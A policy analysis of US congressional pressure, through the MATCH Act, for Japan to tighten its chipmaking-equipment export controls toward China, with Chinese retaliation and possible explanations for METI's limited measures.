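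The House Select Committee on the CCP continued to press Japan in a letter to its embassy in Washington on 15 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *US House China Committee Pressures for Stricter Semiconductor Regulations Targeting Japanese Companies*. The committee warned that the United States could sanction companies that broke US export rules, or deny them chip subsidies. The newspaper says Japanese companies had been waiting for the result of the US presidential election before acting.

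BIS exempted Japan from its main foreign direct product rules in December 2024, and 60 days later METI published draft controls on most of the machines that the US rules covered. It looks as if Japan promised to match the US list in return for the exemption, but neither government has published such an agreement, and METI might have adopted the list anyway.

Hamamoto, who runs a company that sells export control software, thinks Tokyo usually settles the substance of such decisions with Washington in private and presents them as its own national security judgement. The dates are consistent with this view, but he cites no official to support it.

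### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 with support from both parties. He argues that allies have not fully matched US controls and that China exploits the difference (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026).

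As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give U.S. agencies 60 days from enactment to list the machines that China cannot make well in large numbers and the Chinese plants of most concern. They would start negotiating with allies at once. After 150 days they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted equivalent controls, or tell Congress which had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps.

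Allies would have to stop selling the listed machines anywhere in China, except to existing plants whose owners are based outside China and the other countries of concern. The list would include all immersion scanners and all cryogenic etching machines, whatever their performance.

The second set of controls concerns particular companies. Baumgartner's office names five: the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei. All their plants, even those that make only older chips, would count as "covered facilities". Governments would have to refuse licences to supply these plants with almost anything US law covers, not just the listed machines. Chinese toolmakers would also count as covered facilities, which would close the gap for a Japanese company that sells valves to Naura.

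Governments would also have to refuse licences for servicing at these plants. The bill defines servicing to include remote software updates, training and advice on maintenance as well as physical repairs, so a toolmaker couldn't get around the ban by having engineers in Japan help the plant by video link.

If Japan missed the deadline, the United States would apply these controls to Japanese exports itself. It could claim jurisdiction over a Japanese machine directly or restrict how its maker uses the American parts inside it. The bill requires only a slight link to American technology, as the December 2024 rules do, so few complex tools would be exempt. If Japan later adopted matching controls, US officials could lift their own, but they would have to restore them if Japan then weakened its rules. The arrangement would expire after five years.

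Japan's current rules fall well short of this. METI would have to control every immersion scanner again, including the less accurate ones it stopped controlling in September 2024. It would have to refuse licences for China as a matter of policy. It would also need some way to block repairs, and sales of unlisted goods to the named companies, without having to show a link to weapons.

METI could change the scanner entry in time, since its 2023 equipment rule took 114 days from draft to entry into force and its 2025 rule took 117. Amending FEFTA would require approval by the Diet, Japan's parliament, and would probably take more than 150 days. But the bill also accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", so METI might be able to meet part of the requirement by refusing more applications under its existing rules.

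### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act on 22 April that gave allies more time and dropped the names of Chinese companies. The vote was 36 to 8, according to *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a review of the legislative record. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill would limit China's access to the machines and parts it needs most (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

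In June Baumgartner proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, softened the April bill in several ways:

| | April bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to export listed machines to China | Refused | Presumption of refusal |
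| Servicing at covered plants | Licence required, applications refused | Licence required |
| Chinese chipmakers | Huawei and Hua Hong by name; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through an earlier law | Those in the earlier law, if US controls already restricted them; no names |
| Minimum list of machines | All immersion scanners and cryogenic etching machines, among others; 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 unless officials remove an item | 3B001, 3B002 and part of 3B993 |

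Some additions in the June text were tougher on Japan. It expressly suggests removing allies' exemptions from US rules, including the one Japan received in December 2024. It also requires officials to consider controls on components such as the light sources for deep ultraviolet scanners, which Japan's Gigaphoton makes. If the United States extended its controls, BIS would have to write to the heads of toolmakers and parts makers in allied countries to warn them of the penalties.

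Another clause would let US officials keep their findings about allies confidential. This could suit METI, which could restrict sales to certain Chinese plants through individual licence decisions, without announcing a new policy, and have Washington accept that as equivalent.

The House passed its defence bill in July without the MATCH Act. The Senate version reportedly included the act, but a procedural vote on that bill failed on 14 July, and Hamamoto found no further progress by early October.

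Negotiators revived the bill in the autumn by adding it to the final defence package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called this a significant endorsement. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

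Faisal gives the deadline for allies as 150 days again. He says negotiators replaced the ban on servicing with a requirement for US permission. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress had not passed the package as of 5 December but aimed to do so before its holiday recess. If the president signed it on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027.

### Dutch objections and Japanese silence

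The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He wanted Congress to remove the measure from the defence bill and sought support from other European governments. The EU's trade commissioner said allies should agree on export controls through consultation. A senior European official said the White House had answered EU complaints by calling the bill Congress's own initiative.

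Japan's government has apparently made no comparable public statement, although 葉 names Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon among the companies that would face the same pressure as ASML. It may be negotiating in private, as it seems to have done in 2024, so its silence doesn't show that it accepts the bill. It may also have less reason to object than the Netherlands, because the Dutch economy depends heavily on one toolmaker and immersion scanners are the clearest target of every version of the bill.

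### Chinese protests and restrictions

Beijing warned Japan over the 2023 equipment controls and protested again in 2025, over the measures METI published in January and the longer End User List in September. Bloomberg reported a more serious threat in September 2024. It said that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and that Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that China might cut off minerals carmakers need.

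China restricted exports to Japan in 2026, but it gave other reasons. Relations had worsened in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Japan's military and to other users who would strengthen it. It published lists of Japanese companies and institutions in February and June.

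China's June announcement covered 40 Japanese entities. It put 20 on a control list, which prohibits dual-use exports to them, and 20 on a watch list, which brings closer scrutiny. China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's aim as curbing Japan's "re-militarization and nuclear ambitions". *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026) also reports national security grounds. The control list is stricter than METI's End User List, which can still allow clearly civilian sales.

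China's foreign ministry said the June measures concerned only a few organisations and wouldn't affect normal trade. But Japanese business groups had said that Japanese companies were already having trouble buying rare earths for civilian products, according to a reporter's question in Global Times' *Law-abiding and trustworthy Japanese entities have no need to worry* (2026).

Since 8 September, China has required importers of Japanese dichlorosilane to pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2% of a shipment's value (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Chip plants use the chemical to lay down thin films of silicon and other materials on wafers. Shin-Etsu Chemical is among the exporters affected. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, protested and promised an appropriate response.

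Formally, this is an anti-dumping case, in which China says unfairly cheap imports have hurt its producers. The deposits are provisional and the investigation continues. Chan and Yamaguchi place the case among Beijing's measures against Japan since the dispute over Taiwan, and don't link it to METI's controls. The case could also hurt Chinese chip plants, because Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade they need.

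China has aimed much of its criticism of allied chip controls at Washington rather than at the allies themselves. Its foreign ministry attacked the MATCH Act as Donald Trump arrived in Beijing for a state visit (The Next Web, *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*). It objected again in July, when senators tried to add the measure to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

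### Does Japanese law explain the gaps?

Wolf and Weinstein's argument about allied export laws would explain Japan's restraint by the limits of its legal powers. METI can't easily use a system built around weapons to block an unlisted part just because the buyer makes advanced commercial chips.

An unnamed Japanese official made a related argument to Reuters in 2023. According to the account of the interview in Verdict, a business technology site, the official said that Japan couldn't sanction a particular country unless it was directly involved in a conflict, and that naming China was unnecessary anyway because "all you need to do is control the item". This is the only direct explanation from inside the government for not naming China, and it comes from one anonymous person at the start of the period.

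The law could explain the largest gaps, which concern servicing, Japanese citizens working in Chinese plants and supplies to advanced factories. It also explains why Japan's controls on machines cover every destination.

This explanation fits the goods missing from Japan's controls much less well. METI has added dozens of specifications since 2023 without amending FEFTA, and it could have added conventional ion implanters or high-bandwidth memory the same way. It could also have included chipmaking machines in the six groups of its October 2025 reform, which would at least have required exporters to act on known weapons uses. The official's claim about countries is also too broad, because METI already offers easier licences for some destinations than for others.

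If the Japanese government thought it essential to stop repairs in plants that make advanced chips, it could ask the Diet for the power to do so. There is no sign that it has asked since 2023, which suggests that the law is only part of the reason.

### How much do Chinese sales and minerals matter?

The MATCH Act's supporters see a commercial motive. One of them, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, accuses foreign suppliers of taking business that US companies give up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says chipmaking equipment is Japan's second-largest export to China.

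In February 2023, before Japan's first controls, a reporter asked the trade minister how export controls would affect Japanese toolmakers, noting that China had accounted for 33% of their sales in the 2021 financial year (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023). China later accounted for an even larger share of Tokyo Electron's revenue.

METI probably didn't draw up its list mainly to protect these sales, because eight of the 17 machine specifications it added in May 2025 cover etching and deposition machines, Tokyo Electron's main products. Commercial interest better explains the omission of ion implanters, which Japanese companies such as Nissin Ion Equipment make. It doesn't explain the omission of high-bandwidth memory, since none of the leading makers is Japanese.

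Sales could still strongly influence licensing decisions. METI can list a machine to satisfy Washington and then approve most applications to export it. Toolmakers also earn steady income from servicing, which gives the government a reason not to seek new powers over that work.

The fear of losing minerals is harder to test. METI published its draft controls on equipment less than five months after the reported Chinese threats of 2024, so the threats didn't stop it from acting. They may have kept it from going further, especially on servicing, which the Chinese officials had also warned about.

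Hamamoto found that by early October 2026 METI had added nothing aimed at chipmaking equipment to its control list that year. He also found that BIS had published no rule tightening its equipment controls in 2026, so METI had nothing new to match. The pause therefore fits a policy of following Washington just as well as it fits a fearful response to China's export curbs.

### Coordination and doubts about Washington

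METI says it is coordinating with like-minded governments. This explains the quantum controls well, because several European countries adopted nearly the same ones. If METI took its odd performance threshold for AI chips from a shared draft, coordination may also explain that figure, which neither the law nor Japanese sales would account for.

The explanation works less well for the machines added in May 2025, most of which Washington seems to have chosen. But Hamamoto notes that the Netherlands also widened its controls that April to include systems for finding very small defects on wafers, and METI's package has an entry for similar equipment. Overall, "coordination" seems to mean that METI will adopt a technical specification once the United States or several other partners have adopted it. METI has been much less willing to copy American rules about users and services, even after years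 of US pressure.

Doubts about US policy could give Japan another reason to hold back. If Japan cut off Chinese customers, it could lose them permanently, even if Washington relaxed its own rules a year later. No Japanese official appears to have said this publicly. The closest evidence is the report that Japanese companies were waiting for the 2024 US election, which doesn't show that METI was doing the same.

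Such doubts are reasonable. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on exports of some powerful AI chips to China. It had already suspended its 50% ownership rule, and in September the US and Chinese governments announced that they would extend the suspension to 10 January 2027. Congress is moving the other way, as the defence package would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A Japanese official trying to match US policy would have to guess whether Congress or the executive branch will prevail.

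However, these changes came too late to explain most of Japan's decisions. METI had already left servicing unrestricted in 2023 and omitted ion implanters from the January 2025 draft. Doubts about Washington could help explain why METI added no machines in 2026, or why it hasn't copied the 50% rule.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

METI's licensing records would help most in explaining Japan's choices. If METI refused most applications to supply SMIC's advanced plants but approved those for older production, Japan would have been quietly following US aims within its own law. If it approved most applications for both, commercial interest would look much more important. Approval rates before and after January 2026 could also show whether China's export curbs changed METI's behaviour. METI could publish totals for China without naming companies.

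If the MATCH Act became law, it would provide another test. If the Japanese government then asked the Diet for powers over servicing, this would suggest that FEFTA had been an obstacle and that it had lacked a strong enough reason to remove it. If Washington instead certified Japan on the basis of private licensing decisions, that would show that the published rules had been a poor guide to Japanese policy.

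Japan could also let the deadline pass and leave the United States to impose the controls. Tokyo Electron would lose the Chinese sales either way, but the Japanese government could tell Beijing that the decision was Washington's. If METI did this despite having the legal authority to control the machines itself, the most likely reason would be fear of Chinese retaliation.
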